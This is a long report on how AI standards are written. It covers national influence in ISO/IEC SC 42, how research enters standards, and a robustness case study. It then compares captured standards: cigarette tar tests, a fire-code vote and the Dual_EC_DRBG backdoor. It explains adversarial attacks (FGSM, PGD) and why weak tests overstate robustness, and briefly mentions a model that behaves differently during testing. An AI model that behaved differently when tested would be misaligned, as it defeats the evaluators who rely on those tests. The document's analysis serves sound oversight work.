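Few engineers know discrimination law well, and FRA can explain to them how a test for bias relates to it. But its role is advisory, and it arrived late. CEN and CENELEC announced the agreement on 19 January, three days before the public enquiry on EN 18286 closed. FRA is also a permanent member of the Advisory Forum, which gives it a second route to the Commission. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* gives the date of that meeting as 16 November 2026, so the forum has had little time to influence anything.

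### The United States works through companies and NIST

The American government has no direct equivalent of the Commission's powers to request and cite standards. ANSI is a private organisation, and an industry-backed committee called INCITS prepares the American position for SC 42. Federal agencies can take part in that committee alongside companies and other members.

The US government relies more on expertise. NIST employs scientists who study how to measure AI systems, and it offers committees early texts called "zero drafts". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests advanced models and helps to develop voluntary standards, but the department also told it to guard against foreign rules that it considers burdensome for American companies. These tasks could conflict if another country proposed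 a strict safety test that CAISI's scientists thought was sound.

US policy on China is more openly competitive. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in standards bodies to promote American values and counter authoritarian influence. Hennessy and Mügge write that the administration has slowed or left some international initiatives but remains committed to standards work. Their source for that commitment is a 2024 NIST document that predates the administration, so the Action Plan is better evidence of current policy.

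An earlier US restriction on the Chinese company Huawei inadvertently made it harder, for a time, for Americans to argue against Huawei's proposals in standards meetings. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on a list of companies that cannot receive certain American technology without a licence. American companies were unsure whether their engineers could still discuss technical details in meetings that Huawei attended, and some held back. The department changed the rule in 2020 to let them take part, and widened the exception in 2022.

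### China's state plays a larger part

China's member of ISO, the Standardization Administration, is a government agency. The institute that runs the Chinese mirror committee for SC 42 belongs to the industry ministry, although companies supply many of the experts. The government can therefore coordinate its delegation more easily than the US government can. In 2021 the Communist Party and the State Council published a national outline for standardisation that called for more participation in international work. Hennessy and Mügge describe the aim as becoming a rule-maker instead of a rule-taker.

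China hosted SC 42's first meeting in 2018, and Chinese experts led the work on ISO/IEC 5392, a reference architecture for systems that represent and use knowledge. The standard has little to do with surveillance. A Chinese proposal in SC 42 also needs support from other countries, since no national body can start a project alone.

Companies can submit proposals directly to the ITU. In 2019 the press reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing facial recognition standards there. Such standards matter most in countries that lack the resources to write their own and often adopt the ITU's.

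Some influence comes from outside the committees. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so that the results can be compared. Its contributors include Huawei, ZTE and a research academy under China's industry ministry, as well as an expert from Britain's BSI. Such a report could influence what a committee later chooses to work on, though this one states that it does not represent any country's position.

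### Does state backing change the result?

Most of the research on China counts people and posts. Hennessy and Mügge cite work that found growing Chinese representation in ISO and IEC, but also studies that found more European and North American influence in digital standards. Neither finding shows that a government's support changed the text of an AI standard.

State backing may not be enough to get a proposal adopted. In 2019 Huawei, one of the world's largest network equipment makers, joined two Chinese telecommunications companies and China's industry ministry in proposing that the ITU redesign the internet's basic protocols, under the name "New IP". European governments, the United States and many internet engineers objected that the IETF already did this work and that the design could give states more control over networks. The ITU did not take the plan forward. But New IP attracted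 unusual attention, and a less prominent proposal on a narrow technical subject might have met much less resistance.

The EU could gain the most from acting together, because each member state has a vote in ISO, while the United States and China have one apiece. So far it has made little use of this advantage. Interviewees told Hennessy and Mügge that the Commission was wary of seeming to interfere, and one thought it was holding back out of deference to the United States. The October 2026 proposal includes stronger coordination of European positions in international bodies. If it passes, researchers could compare how European countries vote in SC 42 before and after, and check whether the drafts change as a result.

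## How does a research result get into a standard?

For a research result to get into a standard, somebody has to bring it to the committee and argue for it, as with a company's proposal. The ISO/IEC Directives do not assign anyone to search the scientific literature for better methods. ISO/IEC's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) lists six sources of ideas for new work: national bodies, annual planning in the working groups, public workshops, liaison organisations, outreach to conferences and industry groups, and a published collection of more than 185 use cases. Academic papers are not on the list, though a researcher could bring one in through any of the six.

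### From a paper to a "shall"

A researcher who finds that a common test makes AI systems look more reliable than they are may want a standard to require a better one. She could join her national committee, which involves fees, travel and unpaid time, or she could comment from outside, which is cheaper. BSI's *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2*, for example, invited anyone to comment online on a plan to adopt an international AI standard in Europe. Access to drafts varies. Greece's national body, ELOT, put the text of one recent AI draft on its website, while DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) offered the same draft from 76.70 euros. If she comments from outside, though, she won't be in the meeting when somebody has to defend her comment.

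She also has to decide whether to start a new project or change an existing one. A new project needs a sponsor and enough willing countries. That might be worth the trouble for a new test method, but for a single improvement it is much easier to comment on an existing draft.

Editors expect comments on ISO's template, which has fields for the clause, the type of comment, the problem and the exact change the commenter wants. A comment that says only "Recent work shows that this test is unreliable" gives the editor no text to insert, so it needs to include a replacement sentence containing "shall". Under the drafting rules, every requirement must also be objectively verifiable, which rules out "the system shall be sufficiently robust".

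If the working group accepts her sentence, it still has to stay in the text through the ballots and, in a standard for the AI Act, the Commission's assessment. Her research grant could easily run out before those steps are finished.

### What can stop a good method

The most obvious obstacle is that the research may be too new. The Commission's request for AI standards does not require the standards to include experimental research, and NIST looks for topics with "a science-backed body of work" when it prepares proposals for standards committees. A committee may have to publish a technical report on a newer method instead of a standard.

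Different laboratories should also get similar results from the same method. Two laboratories' results for the same system will usually differ by less than 2.8 times the standard deviation between laboratories (1.96 × √2, for 95% of cases). Suppose a test measures how often a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points. Two careful laboratories could then report 2% and 7% for the same chatbot, which would pass in one and fail in the other if the limit were 5%. Regulators generally expect trials in several laboratories before they accept a new chemical test. SC 42 can organise such trials but doesn't have to.

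No rule limits what a test may cost, but the companies in the working group will have to pay for it and will probably object if it is expensive. One SC 42 draft describes a way to estimate a network's uncertainty by running it many times with parts randomly switched off. The draft notes that this can take a lot of computing, and it suggests using fewer runs, which saves money but makes the estimate less precise.

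A patent can keep a method out of a standard. Under the policy that ISO, IEC and the ITU share, a patent owner can offer licences free of charge or on reasonable terms. If the owner refuses both, the committee has to leave the patented method out.

SC 42 also writes for every industry. A test that works only on image classifiers is of little use to a company that makes speech recognition software, so a standard is likely to include that test as an example rather than a requirement.

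A committee that wants to require a procedure from a paper usually has to write it out in its own words and list the paper in the bibliography, which is informative, meaning it sets no requirements. A document that a standard cites as a normative reference does become part of the requirements, but under the Directives, these should preferably be ISO or IEC documents. Few conference papers would qualify, because a document from another publisher has to be widely accepted and authoritative, and its publisher has to agree.

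### Ten years of work on robustness

The best-documented AI example is robustness, which SC 42 defines as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. Such inputs became known as adversarial examples. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes them with little computation. It calculates whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by one small step in that direction.

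A tester who finds no adversarial examples has not shown that none exist. In a small greyscale image of 784 pixels, if each pixel can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10³⁷⁴. Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for all of them at once. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that proved properties of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, so as far as anyone knows, the time needed can grow very quickly with the network's size.

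| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples |
| February 2017 | Katz and colleagues release Reluplex |
| April 2018 | SC 42 holds its first meeting |
| March 2021 | ISO and IEC publish TR 24029-1, an overview of methods |
| July to October 2022 | National bodies vote on the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-2, on formal methods |
| January 2023 | ISO registers the final draft for approval |
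| August 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 24029-2 |
| December 2023 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the 2021 overview |
| December 2025 | SC 42 completes an enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods |

The first requirement came almost ten years after the first paper, and for nearly half of that time there was no committee to approach.

Arnault Ioualalen, chief executive of the small French company Numalis, is the person most visibly behind the series. Numalis describes him as the editor of all the documents in it. Its *Publication of the ISO 24029-1* (2021) hailed the first document as the first AI standard "pushed by France", although it is a technical report rather than a standard. Numalis specialises in formal methods and sells Saimple, a program for analysing and documenting the robustness of AI systems, so it gains if customers have to produce evidence of robustness.

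This helps explain who stayed for the whole series. A company with a product to sell had a reason to keep attending that most of the academics who invented the methods lacked. None of this shows that the text favours Saimple. An editor writes down what the working group decides, and the standard on formal methods covers several competing techniques.

Some academic researchers reached the committee through their own company. LatticeFlow AI says it has contributed to ISO's working group on trustworthy AI since 2020. Its founders include two members of an ETH Zurich group that in 2018 adapted abstract interpretation, an older technique for checking software, to neural networks. The company does not name the documents it worked on, so its part in this series is unknown.

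### What the published documents ask for

The overview, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), groups the methods as statistical, formal or empirical and describes a workflow from choosing a robustness goal to deciding whether the system has met it. It states that protection against adversarial examples works only "to a certain degree" and that measuring robustness is an open area of research. The report gave the committee a shared vocabulary, and the next document refers readers to it for metrics.

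ISO/IEC's second part (2023), a full International Standard, sets out three steps for using formal methods. A developer describes the network mathematically, states the property to prove, and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The property might be that the network gives an image *x* the same label as every image *x*′ whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most a chosen amount ε.

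A stable network can still produce an inconclusive result. Suppose a network labels an image "car" whenever a score is above zero, and the score is *a* − *b* + 0.1, where *a* and *b* both equal the brightness of one pixel. The score is always 0.1, so the label never changes. A simple form of abstract interpretation tracks only the range of each quantity. If the brightness ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the method calculates that the score lies between 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1 and 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. That range includes negative numbers, so the method can't prove that the label stays the same. If the brightness ranges only from 0.46 to 0.54, the method calculates a minimum score of 0.02 and the proof succeeds.

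Under the standard, a developer who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs "shall" state a stability property like the one above and specify the inputs and outputs it covers. But the clauses on stability set no minimum for either. A developer could choose a range of changes so narrow that the proof is easy, describe it accurately, and still meet those clauses.

A comparison with ISO/IEC's enquiry draft (2022) shows how the wording changed after national bodies had voted and commented:

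| Subject | Enquiry draft, 2022 | Published standard, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The range of inputs a network is meant for | "Needs to be determined" by clearly defined attributes | "Shall be determined" by clearly defined attributes |
| Comparing the stability of two networks | For a fair comparison, they "need to have performed the same tasks" | That they perform the same task is a requirement |
| Analysing how much the output varies | Developers shall do this over a whole range of inputs to prove that the output stays within bounds | The same, but only when a developer uses this analysis to check the bounds |

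The first two changes turned advice into requirements, while the third made it clearer that developers don't have to run the analysis. The changes may have been mostly editorial, since ISO standards don't define how binding "needs to" is. The comments are not public, so outsiders can't tell which countries asked for the changes or whether any company objected.

The published standard lists JTC 21 as a collaborator, which the enquiry draft did not. By then JTC 21 also had a proposal to adopt the text unchanged as a European standard. That adoption may have stalled, because a catalogue entry for CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* shows no step after a preliminary review that closed on 10 January 2023. The overview, by contrast, became a European technical report in December 2023 as CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).

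This may be the closest thing to a dropped method in the public record of the series. If SC 42's experts considered and rejected other methods for the series, they did so in working documents that outsiders cannot read.

### What verification can prove now

Verification tools have improved a great deal since the committee began. The aircraft networks in the Reluplex study had 300 hidden units each. By the mid-2020s, α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, could prove properties of image classifiers with millions of parameters. Most of these proofs are local, meaning they cover only small changes to one particular image.

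The standard's introduction says that formal methods can have trouble with scale but describes them as applicable to all types of neural networks. That description is generous, since the largest language models have many thousands of times more parameters than those image classifiers. Faster tools would not be enough, because somebody has to define the property before a tool can check it. It is easy to define every rotation of a picture by up to five degrees, but a useful property for a chatbot might cover every rewording of a question that keeps its meaning, and there is no agreed mathematical definition of that set.

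The developer of a small control network could often prove more than the standard's stability clauses require, but the developer of a large language model could apply those clauses only to properties too narrow to reveal much about safety.

### The draft on statistical methods

Statistical tests can handle much larger systems, because they only need to sample the possible inputs. ISO/IEC's draft of the third part (2025) contains many more requirements than one might expect from the second. Developers have to identify the risks to robustness, set thresholds, justify them in writing and then test the network against them. They also have to keep testing a deployed network with new data, at a frequency that reflects the risk.

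The developer still chooses the threshold. Suppose a network labels 95% of ordinary images correctly but only 80% of noisy ones, a drop of 15 points. If the developer has set the threshold at 20 points, then under the draft the network "shall be considered robust" in that respect. A much worse network that scores 60% and 55% would look more robust on this measure, since its drop is only five points. The developer must set the threshold before the test and so can't relax it after a bad result, but could still pick a lenient one at the start.

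A more technical problem is that the clause on adversarial examples lets developers choose a weak test. It lists FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD) among the methods that "can be used" to alter the inputs, but PGD, which takes many small steps instead of one, is a much stronger attack. In 2017 Aleksander Mądry and colleagues trained an image classifier to resist FGSM. It then correctly labelled about 95% of the images altered by FGSM and none of those altered by PGD. A developer could therefore follow the draft, test only with FGSM, and report an excellent result for a network with almost no defence against PGD.

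A researcher could have corrected this fault with one comment proposing that developers "shall" use an attack with several steps and report how many. The enquiry vote has closed, according to ISO/IEC's record of the project. If the committee accepted such a comment, the change should appear in the next version.

### Why a famous paper has no advantage

The draft of the third part lists ten research papers in its bibliography. It names the methods FGSM and PGD but omits the papers that introduced them, which are among the most cited in the field. Another clause describes a way to estimate the smallest change that would alter a network's decision. The description closely matches CLEVER, a well-known method that Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues published in 2018, but the draft credits a much less familiar paper from 2022. Goodfellow showed in 2018 that CLEVER can overestimate how large a change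 a network withstands. The draft advises against using the method as an absolute measure but doesn't mention this criticism.

A national body's vote counts the same whether or not it has read the research, and the rules give no weight to peer review or citation counts. An expert can use a paper as a technical reason for a comment, but somebody in the meeting has to know about the paper.

There is a case against giving peer review formal weight. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences against adversarial examples from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and one partly. A committee that had written those defences into a standard because they had passed peer review would have had to withdraw most of them. The reviewers lacked the time the researchers had to attack each defence themselves, and SC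 42's procedure does not provide for that either.

### Shorter routes

Research reaches standards committees slowly, and standards bodies and governments have tried several ways to speed it up. SC 42 took just over two years to go from its technical report on robustness to the standard on formal methods. A technical report lets experts agree on terms and compare methods before they debate requirements, but the work can stop there if nobody returns to write the standard.

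Workshop agreements avoid most of the ballots. In CEN, any organisation that joins a workshop can help write and approve its document, without a vote of the national bodies. SATORI, an EU research project, turned its work on the ethical assessment of research into such an agreement in 2017. This route is faster, but the resulting document has less authority. A workshop agreement is not a European standard, so it can't give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

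Organisations with full liaison status in SC 42 can propose new projects as well as comment on drafts. There were 17 in the committee's 2024 business plan, and ISO now lists 26. MLCommons, which publishes benchmarks for AI systems, is one of them and could in principle offer a benchmark as a finished text. No university is on the list, so an academic group would need to work through one of these organisations or a national body.

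StandICT.eu is an EU programme that pays experts for the time they spend on standards work. Its *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 AI — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* links one of its fellows, Patrick Bezombes of France, to the draft on statistical methods. This shows that the money reaches people who work on the relevant texts. Judging what it achieves would require knowing which comments the fellows submitted and which of them the committee accepted.

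### NIST's zero drafts

NIST goes further in its pilot project by writing the text itself. The project began in March 2025, after people involved in AI standards repeatedly told NIST that they needed some standards urgently and a wider range of experts to contribute. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards, describes the project as research done before standardisation and "explicitly meant to feed into formal standards development".

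NIST first asks the public which topics to choose. It then publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it. Finally, it submits the draft to a standards body as a proposal for a new project. A researcher can therefore influence the starting text by email, without joining a national committee or paying a fee. That could matter a good deal, because participants seem to gain a large advantage from bringing the first draft. But the draft has no special status once it reaches the standards body, whose members can rewrite it.

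NIST chose two topics for the pilot. The first document, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), sets out what developers could publish about their models and datasets. NIST released it in July 2026, 16 months after the project began. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gave 16 September as the deadline for comments, and NIST planned at least one more revision before submitting the document. It is too early to tell whether zero drafts save any time.

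The second document, on testing and evaluation, is closer to safety researchers' concerns. As of July 2026 it was still an outline from NIST. NIST intends it as a general framework in which each organisation defines its own requirements and objectives, and has said that it "will not focus on specific" methods, so a researcher with a better test for dangerous behaviour would have no obvious place to put it. NIST may be right that few such tests are mature enough, but a committee that adopted the framework would have to find the methods elsewhere.

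### Text that editors can copy

The AI Standards Lab, a non-profit that grew out of a training programme for AI safety researchers, tries to put research into a form that standards committees can use. Its contributors read the literature and rewrite the parts that a committee might need. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024), by Rokas Gipiškis, Koen Holtman and colleagues, catalogues ways in which general-purpose AI can cause harm and measures that might reduce it.

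They wrote each entry so that it makes sense on its own and does not depend on any country's law. An editor can use an entry, such as the description of a model that behaves differently during testing, without rewriting academic prose. The Lab also placed the text in the public domain, so a committee can copy it without asking permission. Holtman, who has been an expert in JTC 21, knew what its drafters lacked.

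The catalogue can help a committee check that a list of risks is complete, but it does not supply thresholds or show that different laboratories would get the same result from a test. It mixes experimental measures with established ones, so the committee still has to decide which are mature enough to require. No published standard is known to have used the Lab's wording, but this is weak evidence of failure, because editors do not have to acknowledge text they copy from the public domain.

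## When has an interested party written its own method into a standard?

A committee can use ready-made text no matter who wrote it. Tobacco companies and an American intelligence agency supplied such text long before AI safety researchers tried to. Lawsuits and leaks made internal papers from those two cases public, so outsiders know more about them than about any AI standard. In a third case, steel companies kept a rival's product out of an electrical code, and the resulting lawsuit reached the US Supreme Court.

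### How the cigarette test works

ISO's older test for cigarettes uses a smoking machine that draws a two-second, 35 ml puff once a minute until the cigarette has burned down to a set length. A pad traps the particles in the smoke. The laboratory weighs them, subtracts the water and nicotine, and reports the rest as tar.

Many cigarettes have a ring of tiny holes in the filter. The testing machine leaves the holes open, so air comes in and dilutes the smoke. Smokers often cover the holes with their fingers or lips, and they take larger and more frequent puffs than the machine does.

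Suppose air from the holes makes up 80% of each puff. The machine's 35 ml puff then contains 7 ml of smoke. If a smoker covers every hole, the same puff contains 35 ml of smoke, five times as much. A manufacturer can therefore lower the official reading by adding holes, without changing the tobacco.

The World Health Organization's more intense method blocks the filter's ventilation holes and takes a 55 ml puff every 30 seconds. In *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023), the Dutch public health institute RIVM used this method to test 20 cigarettes of every filter brand sold in the Netherlands, and compared the averages with the ISO figures that manufacturers had reported to the EU.

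| Brand | Tar, ISO method | Tar, WHO method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauloises Brunes | 10 mg | 17 mg | 1.7 |
| Marlboro Red | 10 mg | 28 mg | 2.8 |
| Karelia S crème | 3 mg | 30 mg | 10 |
| Marlboro Prime | 1 mg | 17 mg | 17 |

A Gauloises Brunes has ten times as much tar as a Marlboro Prime by the ISO figures, but the same amount in the WHO test. The Karelia, a light cigarette by the ISO figures, gave more tar than a Marlboro Red in the WHO test. Every brand exceeded the EU limits of 10 mg each for tar and carbon monoxide.

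Few people smoke exactly like the WHO's machine either. *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), an article on the Dutch anti-smoking site TabakNee, puts average emissions in actual use at two to three times the ISO figures.

### Who wrote the test

The US Federal Trade Commission, rather than the tobacco companies, specified the first official smoking machine in 1966, and made clear that it was for comparing cigarettes and did not measure what any person inhaled. CORESTA, a research organisation dominated by tobacco companies, published a similar method in 1969. ISO adopted a common version in 1991, after CORESTA had compared results from different laboratories. The method therefore produced agreement between laboratories, which many AI tests still lack, but the results had little to do with what smokers inhaled.

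Much of what we know about ISO/TC 126, the ISO committee for tobacco, comes from the tobacco companies' own files, which they had to publish after legal settlements with American states in 1998. In 1993 an employee in Philip Morris's European research department wrote to a senior manager that the industry controlled CORESTA completely and made up about 80% of the ISO committee. The employee said the best approach was to "do all the technical work within CORESTA" and then have ISO endorse it.

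The employee may have exaggerated, but other records support the account. Only seven of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 meeting identified themselves as representing a national standards body, and two more came from the secretariat. The chair had worked for Imperial Tobacco and reportedly invented a type of ventilated filter.

When government laboratories wanted to take part in CORESTA's experiments on hand-rolled cigarettes, its scientific commission proposed in 1996 that CORESTA settle the methods first and then invite the laboratories to help validate them. At that stage the laboratories could have found that a method gave inconsistent results, but it would have been late to ask whether the method measured the right thing.

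In 1990 the European Community capped tar at 15 mg per cigarette. Philip Morris had expected the limit since 1988 and had put together a team from 23 national markets to harmonise the test methods. According to a company manager writing in 1993, the resulting "new ISO" method lowered readings by about 1 mg. A Marlboro that had measured 15.5 mg, over the limit, now measured about 14.5 mg without any change to the cigarette.

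Harmonisation also had an ordinary purpose, since the national methods had given tar readings that differed by about 10%. But the manager described it as a strategy for dealing with the limit, and the strategy worked.

Rivalry between companies did expose one flaw. In the early 1980s British American Tobacco (BAT) marketed its Barclay cigarette as having 1 mg of tar. Air entered the filter through channels that a smoker's lips would close, and with the channels blocked the cigarette gave 5 mg. Philip Morris objected in court and at ISO meetings. BAT replied, correctly, that all ventilated cigarettes delivered more to people than to the machine.

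In 1989 the two companies agreed that CORESTA would write a new method for filters with channels and leave the results for ordinary ventilated cigarettes as they were. Philip Morris had wanted to remove a competitor's advantage, but it sold ventilated cigarettes too, so it had no reason to ask for a test that blocked the ventilation holes in every company's cigarettes. This is a weakness in the argument that competitors will prevent a standard from being biased.

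### A better test with no legal effect

Companies used the low readings to sell cigarettes as "light" or "mild", and many smokers switched to them believing they were safer. A 2001 review by the US National Cancer Institute found no sign that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. In 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that design changes since the 1950s had raised smokers' risk of one type of lung cancer, and found suggestive evidence that ventilated filters were partly responsible. Nobody knows how many people would have quit if the numbers on the packet had been realistic.

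The WHO published its intense method in 2012, and ISO issued one with similar settings in 2018. For *Chemical characterisation of the vapour emitted by an e-cigarette*, a laboratory followed the ISO version, taking 55 ml puffs every 30 seconds with the ventilation holes fully blocked. But the EU's 2014 tobacco directive requires laboratories to measure tar using the older standard, ISO 4387, so the newer methods don't affect whether a cigarette is legal in the EU.

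In 2018 the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation and 14 other organisations and public bodies asked the national product safety regulator to remove from sale cigarettes that exceeded the limits in normal use. The regulator refused, and a court in Rotterdam referred the dispute to the EU's highest court (case C-160/20).

In *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive, ruling that the tobacco industry's part in writing the ISO standards did not make it invalid. The court also declined to judge the directive by the studies the Dutch court had mentioned, because they appeared after lawmakers adopted the directive in April 2014. Researchers had been criticising the method for decades by then.

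The ruling still helped the foundation. The Court held that the ISO standards bound the tobacco companies, which could obtain them from national standards bodies, but not the general public, because the EU had never published them in its Official Journal. If the standards did not apply to the foundation, the Rotterdam court would have to decide whether the measurements suited cigarettes "consumed as intended".

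In November 2022 the Rotterdam court found strong indications that filter cigarettes broke the limits and gave the regulator six weeks to start enforcing the law properly (DutchNews.nl, *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules*, 2022). The regulator, the health ministry and several tobacco companies appealed, and the appeal court sent more questions to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

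In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union said in *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) that people must have free access to standards that a health law relies on, and that the EU must pay for that access. But the foundation had been able to consult these standards, so it could not insist on a different method. TabakNee points out that somebody who had not seen them might have been able to.

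The Dutch appeal court applied the ruling in October and ended the case, as Nieuws.nl's *College wijst strengere meetmethode sjoemelsigaretten af* (2026) reported. The ISO method is still the legal one, although the government's laboratory wants the WHO method in the law. According to TabakNee, the regulator and the ministry also agree in principle that the present method is inadequate.

Only a revision of the directive is likely to change this now. Replacing only the method would put every brand that RIVM tested over the limit, so lawmakers would also have to choose new limits or accept an effective ban. ISO also lists groups for vaping products, heated tobacco and nicotine pouches in the same tobacco committee.

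### Walkie-talkies at a fire-code meeting

An electrical code already approved steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. American steel companies needed to keep plastic conduit out of the code, and had no test to promote.

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law with little or no change. In 1980 a maker of PVC conduit proposed adding its product to the next edition. The manufacturer said plastic was easier to bend and cheaper to install, but there was some scientific basis for concern that it might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, so it then needed only a simple majority vote at the annual meeting.

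Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met with other steel interests to plan for that vote. According to the majority opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), reproduced on FindLaw, they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied alone recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. The group spent over $100,000 on fees and travel. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke there to explain their opposition.

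The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If five of the recruits had stayed at home, it would have passed, and without any of the 230 the result would have been about 390 to 164 in favour. The recruits therefore decided the final outcome, unlike the countries that joined late to vote on Microsoft's document format.

The association's board found that the steel group had got around the rules but had not broken them, and it rejected an appeal. The plastic manufacturer then sued under antitrust law. Allied admitted that it had conspired to exclude the product and had a financial interest in doing so. The jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but had still subverted the consensus process. It awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, which was tripled by law to $11.4 million.

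Companies that jointly lobby a government for a law are generally immune from antitrust claims, even if the law would hurt their competitors. Allied's main defence was that this immunity covered its actions, because influencing the code was a way of influencing the governments that adopt it. The trial judge accepted this and overturned the verdict, but an appeals court restored it. In June 1988 the Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court by seven votes to two.

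Under the resulting rule, a party with an economic interest that takes part in deciding a product standard for a private association that includes market participants has no lobbying immunity for the effect the standard has in the market by its own force. Following the association's rules does not by itself protect the party, because an association could adopt rules with no safeguards.

The Court did not decide whether the steel companies would have had to pay for harm caused by governments adopting the code, because the jury awarded nothing for it. It also left open exactly what conduct during standard-setting breaks antitrust law. Antitrust law is meant to protect competition, so it is a poor remedy when every company in an industry wants the same weak safety test.

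The steel companies may have been partly right about safety. The 1984 edition of the code allowed plastic conduit, but only in buildings less than three storeys high. Committee members can believe their own safety argument and still have an interest in winning it, which is one reason accusations of bad faith are hard to settle.

### The random numbers that somebody could predict

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, so computers need random numbers. They usually get them from a generator, an algorithm that stores a secret number called its state and calculates each output from that number. Anyone who learns the state can predict later outputs, including encryption keys.

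Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. At each step the generator multiplies *Q* by its state to get the output, and *P* by its state to get the next state. The standard printed both points without explaining how they were chosen.

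An example with ordinary numbers shows the danger. If *Q* is 3, *P* is 15 and the secret state is 7, the generator outputs 7 × 3 = 21 and changes its state to 7 × 15 = 105. An eavesdropper sees only the 21. But if she knows that *P* is 5 times *Q*, she can calculate the new state, 21 × 5 = 105.

Anyone can find the 5 by dividing 15 by 3, but with points on a curve, only the person who made the points is likely to know the multiplier. The real generator also drops 16 bits of each output, but a laptop can easily try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities.

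The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American communications and breaks into other people's. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) reports that the NSA pushed NIST to include the generator in ANSI X9.82, an American standard for random numbers whose first draft came out in 2004.

In October of that year a NIST employee asked one of the other drafters where *Q* came from. The drafter replied that *Q* was essentially a public key made from a random private key, and that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating it more openly. Anyone who held such a private key could predict the output. NIST released the reply ten years later.

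ISO included the generator in a standard in 2005, and NIST in its own guidance in 2006. The New York Times later quoted an NSA memo about the standards work: "Eventually, N.S.A. became the sole editor."

Cryptographers published warnings early. In 2006 they showed that the generator's output was slightly biased, which is a bad sign in a generator meant to be secure. The generator was also far slower than the alternatives. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed at a conference that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret that let them predict the output. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door, and they had no way of knowing whether anyone held the secret.

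NIST allowed users to generate their own points, but a product that needed official US security certification had to use the ones in the standard. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) notes that Dual_EC_DRBG remained one of four approved generators. The security company RSA made it the default in its BSAFE software library. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that set this default. RSA denied ever knowingly weakening its products.

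Nobody has published a confirmed case of the NSA using the weakness to read messages. The best-documented damage came from someone else's attack on Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment. Juniper's firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with the company's own *Q*. In 2012 intruders replaced that *Q* with one they had presumably chosen, which would have let them decrypt customers' private connections. Juniper did not disclose the change until December 2015.

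In September 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One goal of a project described in the documents was to "Influence policies, standards, and specification for commercial public key technologies", as quoted in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016). The reports referred specifically to a back door in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator. It removed the generator from its draft guidance in April 2014 and published the final version without it in 2015.

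One reason NIST gave was that the standard did not describe where its default points came from. The standard had never described this, and a NIST employee had asked about it nine years earlier. I find this the most uncomfortable part of the story, because NIST could have acted on the same reason in 2007.

How much the leaks proved is still slightly uncertain. *Applications of Certified Randomness* treats them as confirming that the NSA installed the back door on purpose, while *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) calls the back door "alleged". Nobody has published the secret number. But the NSA had the opportunity and a stated aim, and it had blocked a more open way of choosing the points, so an innocent explanation is hard to believe.

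An outside review in 2014 urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST had held no open competition for the random number generators, although it had used one to choose its main encryption algorithm a few years earlier.

### How far the pattern fits AI

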